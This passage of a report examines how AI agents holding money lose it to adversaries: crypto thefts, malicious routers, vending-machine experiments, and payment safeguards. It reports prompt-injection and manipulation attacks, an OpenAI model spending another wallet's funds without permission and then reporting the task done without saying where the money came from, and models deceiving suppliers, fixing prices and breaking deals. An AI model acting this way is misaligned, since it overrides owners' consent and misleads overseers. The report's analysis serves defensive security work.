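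A second incident at Bankr shows that a stolen key can be hard to tell from a deceived agent. On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the loss from Grok's wallet, Bankr announced on X that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to reimburse users. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports conflicting explanations. Yu Xian, who founded the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost the ether in one of the wallets, said there was no sign that anybody else had logged into his Bankr account, which points to a stolen key.

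Bankr's advice to its users fits a stolen key somewhat better. It told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malicious software, though a company would probably give that advice as a precaution anyway. The amount stolen is also unclear. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and Yu linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker, though some of that money could have come from elsewhere. The thief took Allred's ether but left his memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes and can be hard to sell in quantity. Lobstar Wilde's fortune was mostly in memecoins.

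The incident suggests that an agent couldn't protect its savings simply by spreading them among its copies. If all the copies kept their wallets with the same service, a single breach could empty all the wallets.

### Compromised software

An attacker can steal from an agent without manipulating its model, by taking over a system the agent relies on. Aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker on 18 March 2025. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the person who runs the agent, known as 0rxbt, says that someone broke into the dashboard its operators use to control it, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The attacker issued two malicious replies, and the agent made the transfer.

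That statement came from someone with an interest in the matter. The price of the agent's own token fell by more than 21% that day, and investors might worry more about an agent that strangers could persuade to hand over its money than about a weak password. The Block initially suspected that the attacker had coaxed the agent through social media posts, and noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), a machine-written summary, also attributes the theft to unauthorised access to the dashboard, but it probably draws on the same statement and so adds little independent support.

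If 0rxbt is right, a test of the model alone wouldn't have found the weakness, because the orders came through a channel reserved for the agent's operators and the agent had little reason to doubt them. A better model might have questioned a request to send $100,000 to an unfamiliar address. But an attacker who controls the dashboard may also be able to change the agent's instructions or turn off its checks.

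Another weak point is the connection between an agent and the model it uses. Some developers send requests through a router, a service that forwards them to one of several language models and returns the answers, which can be cheaper than dealing with each provider directly. The router can read and alter everything that passes through it, including the commands that make an agent pay. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances, 2026) describes a study in which University of California researchers tested 428 routers. Nine inserted malicious code into the commands, and one took ether from a researcher's wallet. Some malicious routers behaved normally for 50 or more requests first, so a short trial would not have exposed them.

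About 2% of the routers tested inserted malicious code, and it is unusual to have a rate like this. The share of agents that lose money through routers could be higher or lower, because the researchers didn't count how many agents use each one. Most of the routers were free services from public online communities, which a careful company might avoid. An agent with very little money would have more reason to use them, especially if it couldn't open an account with a regular provider.

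### Dishonest sellers

A self-sustaining agent has to buy resources such as computing power, data and access to models. A dishonest seller may take payment and supply nothing, or supply something worse than promised. The agent can lose money this way just by trusting the seller's description of the product, even if its software works as intended and its memory contains no false instructions.

Good real-world evidence is scarce. The router study comes closest, because the researchers bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and one of them inserted malicious code that could rob its paying customers. The problem of dishonest sellers overlaps with that of compromised software, but the remedies differ. An agent can check a seller's reputation before buying, whereas protection against altered commands has to work every time the agent uses the service.

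Dishonest sellers may not be rare, even though few cases are known. A theft from a famous wallet attracts attention within hours, but an overpriced server looks like an ordinary expense. The buyer may never notice the overcharge, or may regard it as just a bad purchase. A seller could also fill search results with false reviews, which might well mislead an agent that relies on web searches as heavily as the models in CAIA did.

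The following table lists the reported losses, together with how much of each counts as adversarial under the definitions used here.

| Case | What failed | Reported loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aixbt, March 2025 | Security of the operators' dashboard, according to 0rxbt | About $100,000 | All of it |
| Patlan and colleagues' real transfer on ElizaOS, 2025 | The agent obeyed a stranger's reply | 0.001 ETH, roughly two dollars | All of it, though researchers staged the attack |
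| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | The agent's record of its own balance, after a plea for help | Tokens valued at about $250,000 to $441,000, sold for about $40,000 | At most about $310 |
| Owockibot, February 2026 | Secrecy of the wallet's keys | About $2,100 | All of it, even if the agent leaked the keys by mistake |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 4 May 2026 | Bankrbot treated Grok's translation as an order | $155,000 to $200,000, with 80% returned | All of it, before the return |
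| Bankr, 19 May 2026 | Disputed: stolen keys or a deceived agent | Total unconfirmed; up to $150,000 from one of 14 wallets | All of it |

### Agents that take money

So far the adversaries have been people, even where they worked through a chatbot. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which a model took funds on its own initiative. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the incident took place on 26 June, after OpenAI had asked an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. Part of the job was to install programs on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum that charges fees in test tokens with no market value. The model could work out its own way to complete the task, but it had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it found.

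*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model first tried to get free test tokens from developer services. When that failed, it turned to recovery phrases, the series of words that can regenerate a wallet's keys. Some phrases are public because developers use them as examples. The model wrote a program that checked 362 addresses derived from such phrases, found one with enough test tokens, and used it to pay the fees.

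The model's recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether it had permission and concluded that using the wallet was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no real value. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds, citing another news site, that the model regarded the funds as effectively abandoned. The model then reported that it had finished the work, without saying where the money came from. OpenAI did not find the incident until 25 September, three months later, after it had expanded its monitoring. In its report, the company objected that the model had substituted its own estimate of the harm for the account holder's permission.

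The model was trying to finish a programming task, and nobody had asked it to steal. An agent that holds money may therefore face other agents that aren't particularly interested in robbing it but need funds for something else. A program can check several hundred wallets quickly, so even a small balance protected by a weak key could be worth finding.

The incident is weaker evidence about real money, because the model justified its action by the tokens' lack of value. The Free Press Journal relays the correct observation that the same action on Ethereum's main network would have taken real ether. But if the tokens had been worth something, the model might have stopped, or it might have found another justification. OpenAI redacted the amount and the wallet's address, and the owner remains unidentified, so we cannot tell whether the owner noticed. There is also no sign that the wallet belonged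 to an agent. If it had, the agent would have seen an ordinary payment signed with its own key, and after a crash like Lobstar Wilde's it might have assumed it had made the payment itself.

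## How much have agents lost in experiments with adversaries?

Incident reports rarely include how many agents kept their money, but researchers who run an experiment know how many agents they started and can track what each one spent. The longest series of experiments comes from Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems by having them run real and simulated vending machines. The agent has to keep a balance while paying suppliers and serving customers, either of whom may try to cheat it.

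### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler, so anyone who wanted to exploit the agent had to do it as a customer.

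The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave. Anthropic found that Claudius refused requests for harmful items, but employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and it let many other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would stop the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

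The shop lost money, but it is hard to say how much of the loss adversaries caused. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. In its first account, Anthropic blamed the agent for quoting prices without research, which would make this an ordinary mistake. Six months later, Anthropic wrote that mischievous employees had goaded the agent into selling at a loss. Both explanations could be true. Customers are adversaries if they invent an entitlement to a low price, but not if they merely ask for one, since asking deceives nobody and a shopkeeper can refuse. Claudius also put money at risk on its own by telling customers for a time to pay into an account that didn't exist.

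The December 2025 instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check the price and delivery time before answering a request. A second agent, named Seymour Cash, supervised it, set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

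After the supervisor, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but these figures overstate the improvement. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gives up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the supervisor, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. It gives more credit to the fixed procedures.

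According to Anthropic, employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which partly explains the fall in discounts. Some instead tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the supervisor. Claudius eventually announced that staff had elected a colleague as the actual head of the business, and the people running the project had to take back control.

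The possible losses were low because the agent couldn't buy anything without going through a person and the business was small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports just over $14,000 in total sales across seven machines, or about $2,000 a machine.

Once its own staff had grown used to the shop, Anthropic invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent there began with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, among other things. Reporters talked the first version into giving its stock away. The agents in the second version accepted the reporters' forged documents, including board papers that supposedly removed the supervisor's authority. The newspaper put the losses at more than $1,000, which exceeds the starting balance. This doesn't count as a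 drain because the business lost the money over many purchases and giveaways, but the result would be the same for an agent without a sponsor.

The newsroom trial is the clearest case of a real business failing under deliberate pressure, but each version of the software was tried there only once, against reporters who were trying to break it and had a story to write. The comparison with the San Francisco shop is still useful, because the second version lost money in the newsroom using the same procedures that had been making a profit in the shop, where colleagues had lost interest in tricking the agent.

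### A simulated year with dishonest suppliers

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs simulates the whole business so that every model faces the same conditions. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year, paying a fee of $2 a day. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The agent has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set the prices.

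According to Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, this second version of the benchmark added adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The adversarial suppliers may quote far more than the goods are worth, or change the terms once the agent has shown interest. Other suppliers are honest but still try to get a good price. The score is the balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. This is an incomplete measure of retention because it combines earning and keeping in one number.

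The following averages come from Anthropic and from press and trade accounts of Andon Labs' results. "High" and "Max" are settings for how much a Claude model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Max | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, High | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, High | $5,787 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
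| Claude Opus 4.8, Max | $2,992 |

Opus 5's figure, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls a record, is only $245, or about 2%, above Opus 4.7's. With five runs each, a gap that small could easily be luck. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would leave roughly $63,000 at the end of the year, so the best model reached about 18% of that.

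On average, every model in the table finished with more money than it started with, so they could all cover their costs in this simulated world. The averages don't measure how much money went to dishonest suppliers. In one run, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, paid a supplier before settling what it was ordering, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. The loss was adversarial only if the supplier knew it couldn't deliver. Either way, a cautious buyer would have waited for a written order before paying, so the same carelessness exposes an agent to both bad luck and fraud.

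### The case of Claude Opus 4.8

Scores in the vending simulation rose with each new Claude Opus model until Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's pre-release tests, reports that it outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability evaluations. In the vending simulation, however, it did much worse, and at Max effort it finished with just over a quarter of Opus 4.7's balance.

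Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. The new model did not misbehave in the simulation the way Opus 4.7 had, but it was more susceptible to scammers and got worse deals from other agents. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business ability without causing dishonesty.

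Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership" that a supplier offered as an extra. The agent began with $500, so it must have earned at least $8,500 beyond its other costs to pay for the membership. That is more than Opus 4.6 had at the end of an average year. A test that measured only the agent's earnings would have rated this run a success.

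It seems right to count the payment as an adversarial loss and not just a bad purchase, because Andon Labs lists it among the scams and knows how its own suppliers behave.

The scams can't explain the whole drop in the score. If the $9,000 run was one of the five behind the Max result, that payment reduced the average by about $1,800, or 23% of the $7,945 gap between the two models. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, which affected every purchase. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

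The results at the two effort settings further complicate Anthropic's explanation. On High, Opus 4.8 trailed Opus 4.7 by $2,184, just over a quarter of the gap on Max. The training was absent at both settings, so something else made the Max result so bad. Andon Labs suspects memory loss. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens on Max as on High, so it filled its working memory sooner. When that memory fills up, the software compresses the agent's history into a summary, and details are lost. This happened more than twice as often on Max. An agent that has lost its record of a supplier's earlier behaviour may well trust the supplier again, but Andon Labs offers memory loss as a hypothesis about the overall score and hasn't tied it to particular scams.

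A different kind of test gives some support to Anthropic's explanation. The system card also reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, although the gap closed in practice once Anthropic applied its additional safeguards. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives the missing training as the likely cause here too. Only Anthropic could confirm the cause, by training the same model with and without that component and comparing the two.

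*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* concludes more broadly that dropping the business training produced a more trustworthy model, and asks which other fields of knowledge make models less honest. The evidence comes from one training component in one model. That component taught business skills and resistance to adversaries together, so the dishonesty may have come from the business skills. The result therefore doesn't establish the worrying possibility that an agent can learn to resist cheats only by learning to cheat.

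### Agents against each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines in the same place. They can email each other and trade, and customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The adversaries are other language models that nobody has instructed to cheat.

Agents began to take advantage of one another in experiments early in 2026. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sold stock to GPT-5.2, which desperately needed it, at markups of 22% to 75%, and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers. The markups are hard bargaining, but the bad advice is closer to an attack. The victim's money goes to the supplier and the adviser gains only a weaker competitor, so a record of who received the money would not show the adviser's role.

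Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar conduct by Claude Fable 5, a model released in June. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a lower quote from a competitor, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could control the rival's prices. In five Arena runs, it was the only agent to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran later, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

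Despite its scheming, Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had rejected every invitation to fix prices, so an agent can do well among dishonest competitors without joining in.

In July 2026 the contestants were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. According to TechCrunch's account of the opening, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up only one cent of a 65-cent margin and could expect to win nearly all the customers until the others noticed.

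The Japanese technology site TechFeed, also relaying TechCrunch, reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

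Accounts of the result conflict. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, and TechRepublic also ties that figure to competition. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 earned $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, and that the competition ended with about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechFeed's version is more plausible because it gives a separate figure for each contestant and explains where the $11,182 came from. If it is correct, Sol won narrowly and Kimi K3, which broke the fewest agreements, came a distant last.

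Nobody took money from Kimi K3's account, so its shortfall of roughly $4,000 should not be counted as an adversarial loss. An agent that sells little because it kept its price up misses out on income rather than losing money it already had. Some of the gap may also reflect weaker management, since Kimi K3 might have come last even among honest competitors. But deception that reduces income can still bankrupt an agent that has daily fees to pay. Paired runs could measure the damage if the comparison run had the same competitors and required them to keep their agreements.

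Like the agents in Chopra's runs, Claude models often recognise that they are in a simulation, and here they use that to justify their behaviour. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because the customers weren't real. The simulations may therefore exaggerate the dishonesty and the losses. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

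### Beyond vending machines

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The researchers had some sellers manipulate the buyers, for example with fake credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but the strongest prompt injections affected it. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers when attacked with prompt injection. All five models date from 2025 or earlier and the money was simulated, but the share of payments that an attacker redirects measures exploitability more directly than a final balance does.

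Agents can also lose money to honest opponents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents haggled on behalf of employees over their real belongings. Agents running on Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than those running on the smaller Haiku, by a few dollars per item, and the people with the weaker agent generally didn't notice. If nobody deceived anyone, such losses don't meet the definition of adversarial loss. They resemble Opus 4.8's trouble with honest suppliers. An agent that trades all day with better negotiators could lose more this way than to occasional fraud.

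*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting without trade. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and control of a computer, and some of the researchers tried to subvert them. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and fell for false identities. Some consumed computing resources without limit. The study did not measure financial losses, but an agent that pays its own server bill could run out of money because a stranger gave it an endless task. Several agents also reported finishing jobs that they hadn't finished, so an owner or evaluator who relied on an agent's own account of its finances could miss a loss.

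### Size, differences between models and direction

Agents in experiments lost far less money than those in the cryptocurrency cases, where single thefts exceeded $100,000, mainly because they held less. Their losses could still be total relative to what they held. The newsroom business lost more than its starting capital, and the most vulnerable models in Microsoft's market sent every payment to the wrong seller.

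Losses at the other extreme may be very small. If the $9,000 membership was all that Opus 4.8 lost to fraud in five runs, it lost an average of $1,800 a run, and Opus 4.7 lost about $60 a run, or 0.5% of its final balance. The true figures are probably higher, since Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have fallen for only one scam. Still, there was a thirtyfold difference between consecutive models from the same developer, and the more capable model lost more. An evaluator couldn't have predicted this from the models' scores in programming or office work.

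Agents have become better at running these businesses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money in an office in early 2025, its successors made a profit there by the end of the year, and the best simulated result roughly doubled between Gemini 3 and Opus 5. It is much less certain that agents have become harder to exploit, because the office customers lost interest and a higher final balance could come from better prices or fuller shelves, with losses to fraud unchanged. In the one published comparison of payments to fraudsters, Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Opus 5's record suggests that Anthropic has since fixed part of this problem, but Opus 5 could have earned more while still paying the same scammers.

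## Which protections for money can an agent use?

The agents in these experiments relied mostly on their own judgement. People and firms can also turn to banks, courts and the police. Whether an agent can get the same help depends mainly on who is responsible for it.

### Banks, courts and police

An agent with a legal owner, such as a company that lets it spend from the company's account, is covered by the owner's protections. If a shop takes a card payment and sends nothing, the owner can ask the card issuer to reverse the payment. Someone who runs an agent anonymously would need an account in a false or borrowed name, and disputing a payment invites questions about that name. A rogue agent has the same difficulty, and if it earned its income by fraud, its victims' banks might take the money back by reversing the payments.

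Banks also reimburse some victims of fraud, but even a legal owner can't count on a refund for a payment an agent made. The rules usually distinguish payments the account holder authorised from payments someone else made without permission, and an agent's payment can fall between the two. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in these records connects the charge to the task. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects similar disputes when attackers manipulate an agent through prompt injection, and thinks existing rules on unauthorised payments offer only partial analogies.

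Deposit insurance helps less than its name suggests. It repays depositors when a bank fails, and it doesn't cover a theft from the account.

An owner can also sue a thief or go to the police, if someone can find the thief. An anonymous owner would have to reveal their identity first. A rogue agent isn't a legal person, so it can't sue in its own name. It could send the police a tip, but they would be more likely to seize its money than to return it. A thief who knows this has less to fear from robbing a rogue agent.

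Identity checks protect honest customers by making a thief's bank account easier to trace, and they also keep rogue agents out of banks. A rogue agent can more easily use reputation, by reading reviews before it pays a supplier and by trading under a lasting pseudonym. Marino and Juels mention a proposal to put registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain so that agents can deal with strangers. But a cheat can abandon a bad name and register another, so a good record is weak evidence of honesty unless it is long or was expensive to build.

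The following table gives the general position, though the rules differ between countries.

| Protection | Agent with a legal owner | Agent run by an anonymous person | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reversal | Yes, for card payments and some others | Only through an account in a false or borrowed name | Only through such an account, with no person to answer the bank's questions |
| Fraud reimbursement | Sometimes; unclear if someone deceived the agent | Unlikely | No |
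| Deposit insurance | Yes, but only if the bank fails | Doubtful if the name is false | No |
| Courts | Yes, through the owner | Only by giving up anonymity | No |
| Police | Yes, through the owner | Only by giving up anonymity | No, and they might seize its money |
| Identity checks | Yes | Some benefit, but also an obstacle | Mostly an obstacle |
| Reputation | Yes | Yes, under a pseudonym | Yes, under a pseudonym |

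### Doing without a bank

A bank holds its customers' money and carries out their payments, so it can refuse to serve an agent, and it can also stop or reverse a theft. No institution has that control over cryptocurrency, so an agent can use it without anyone's consent, but has no one to reverse a theft.

Exchanges and custodial wallets keep some control over the money, and so do the issuers of the largest stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency), which can freeze coins at a particular address. But the victim has to quickly persuade one of these companies to act, and the company may well ask who the victim is. A thief who robs an agent can also avoid these controls by using exchanges with lax identity checks or services that obscure where money came from, as Marino and Juels worry harmful agents will do.

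Smart contracts can replace some of what a bank or court does. A contract can hold a buyer's payment and release it only when the seller delivers, so neither has to trust the other. This works best when a program can check the delivery, as with a data file. It is harder to write a contract that checks whether a rented server is as fast as the seller promised.

### Controls on payments

Technical controls limit what an agent can pay, regardless of what it believes. The simplest is a spending limit. The agent in the earlier example earns $30 a day, spends $24 and has saved $600. If a limit of $30 a day covers all its payments, an adversary who fools it every day after it has paid its bills can take its $6 daily surplus but not its savings. If the adversary takes money before the agent pays for its server, the agent may reach the limit and miss that day's bill with $600 still in its wallet.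 The limit also prevents the agent from buying a $700 copy of itself unless somebody raises the limit. If the agent can raise it, an adversary can try to persuade the agent to do so.

An agent without an owner could put its savings in a smart contract that releases at most $30 a day. According to Marino and Juels, even a contract's creator can't change its code after deploying it, so nobody could trick the agent into lifting the limit. But the agent also couldn't lift the limit for a good reason or fix any flaws in the code, and agents like those in SCONE-bench could exploit those flaws.

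A list of approved payees would block a payment that a false memory had redirected to an attacker's address. It wouldn't have stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from buying its $9,000 "membership" if the supplier was already on the list. Businesses also sometimes need new suppliers, so somebody has to decide which ones to add.

A wallet can instead require several signatures, so that an adversary has to deceive or rob more than one signer. Suppose a fraudulent request fools each signer 7% of the time. If two signers judge it independently, it fools both about 0.5% of the time:

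0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049

Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes when they read the same message, so the request might fool both nearly 7% of the time. Anthropic suspected that the supervisor in its office shop had this weakness. An owner can solve the problem by holding one of the keys. A rogue agent would have to use a different model as the second signer or trust a person.

### The case for securing the system

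*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, makes the general case for controls outside the model. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model proposes an action, and separate software called a reference monitor checks it against a written policy before it is carried out. If the policy forbids a payment, the monitor blocks it, whether the proposal came from an attack, an error or the model's bad objective.

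According to the paper, training can make models harder to fool, but it is not enough. Attackers repeatedly got past the defences researchers built into image-recognition models, and have continued to do so with language models. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer each time.

One of the three mechanisms the researchers recommend is separating instructions from data. Computer processors do this by letting an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that incoming data can't run as a program. Language models have no equivalent barrier. Developers can mark outside text as data, but the researchers describe most current methods as best-effort, and persistent attackers have evaded them. Even perfect separation wouldn't protect an agent from a plausible lie, such as a false claim that an invoice is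 unpaid, because a lie needn't contain an instruction.

The next mechanism is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that pays for servers doesn't need to send money to strangers on social media. But users describe tasks in ordinary language, and someone has to translate those descriptions into exact rules. If another language model does this, it may get the rules wrong.

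The last protection is information flow control, which labels data by its origin and restricts where it can go. For example, a rule could block payments to an address that came from an email. But a model mixes all its inputs, so for now the system has to assume that each output depends on all of them. Before long every output carries every label, and the system must either block useful work or make exceptions.

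As evidence, the paper analyses eleven real attacks on AI products. In one, a malicious web page or document planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. The researchers blame a design that let outsiders influence a trusted memory and let the app contact any server. The analysis shows that established security principles can explain the attacks. It is weaker evidence that following those principles would have prevented them, because the researchers analysed the attacks afterwards and didn't rebuild the products to test them again. The evidence is also less direct for protecting money, because most of the attacks involved stolen data or control of a computer.

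Payments may be easier to protect than data in one respect. According to the paper, formal rules can't readily express ideas such as "sensitive" or "harmful", whereas a program can check every payment's amount and destination exactly. A program still can't easily tell whether the payee is honest or the price is fair.

One objection is that a capable agent will break through the controls. The paper responds with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers had blocked direct internet connections, but the agents reached the internet through a shared service for fetching software. The researchers conclude that the controls were incomplete but the principle still holds. That is plausible, though one could describe almost any breach this way. The incident also shows that the controls restrict the agent as well as its adversaries,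 so an agent that escapes them loses their protection.

### Payment standards

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, builds some of these checks into purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, released in April 2026. The agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. The user then approves two signed records, called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of the cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different purchase. If the user will be away, they approve limits in advance and the agent signs each purchase with its own key. The merchant and the provider of the payment credential check that the purchase falls within those limits.

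The signatures can prove that nobody altered a purchase after approval, but not that the agent chose it for good reasons. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes AP2's own security document: "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". The protocol relies on limits to contain the damage. One of Google's two sample shopping agents leaves the list of limits empty, and the accompanying software finds no violation in an empty list. That sample is for purchases a user confirms in person, so its safety depends on the user noticing a bad one.

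Louck and colleagues tested the Google models that the sample agents use by default. In 73.3% of trials, one factual claim in a product description steered the agent to a more expensive item, and the resulting cart was still consistent with the merchant's listing. The attack succeeded against another company's model in only 1.2% of trials, so not every model is this vulnerable. They propose flagging unauthorised spending and asking the user to confirm it, which only works if the agent has a user. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2, so nobody yet knows how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

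AP2 also doesn't determine who bears a loss, although Luitel points out that its records could help to settle a dispute. A rogue agent would struggle to use AP2, because a mandate counts as authorised only if the party checking it accepts the user's credential or trusts the company behind the agent.

The x402 standard, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, requires less of the payer and suits an agent that has a wallet but no bank account. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that a server answers an agent's request with the web's "Payment Required" code and a price in stablecoins, and the agent can pay without human approval. A company called a facilitator checks the proof of payment and settles the payment on the blockchain. By one estimate, x402 was handling about $600 million a year in early 2026.

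Checking the payment doesn't ensure that the buyer gets anything for it. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found that because of weaknesses in x402, a buyer could pay and be refused service, or take a service without paying. An agent that buys computing power and sells its own work could therefore lose money as both buyer and seller. Facilitators add another risk, because many traders share them. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) examines 15 facilitators, which together have more than 60,000 sellers and 360,000 buyers, and includes theft of assets among the attacks that their errors could allow. Separate projects offer refunds and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until delivery, and *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites some of them. An agent would have to know about these projects and find sellers who accept them.

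### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would make large online platforms admit AI agents that their users have authorised. Agents would have to follow their users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep records in real time. Their providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules.

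The bill might reduce theft by raising security standards, but it has no rule for who bears the loss when an adversary manipulates an agent. Luitel adds that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect a user's instruction to the final payment across different companies. The buyer of the unwanted shirt would need those records.

The bill also would not protect a rogue agent, since it covers agents that act for a user. CyberScoop reported that the June draft would have made providers link each agent to its human operator's identity. The bill was still before the committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that by 7 October senators had left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, Warner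 will have to reintroduce it.

### Testing with and without an owner's controls

An owner's controls can make a model look better at keeping money than it is. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is more vulnerable to prompt injection than its predecessor, but a test of the products with Anthropic's additional safeguards would have rated the two about equal. Those safeguards would not protect a copy run by someone who stole the model's weights, or an agent that copied itself to a server outside its developer's control.

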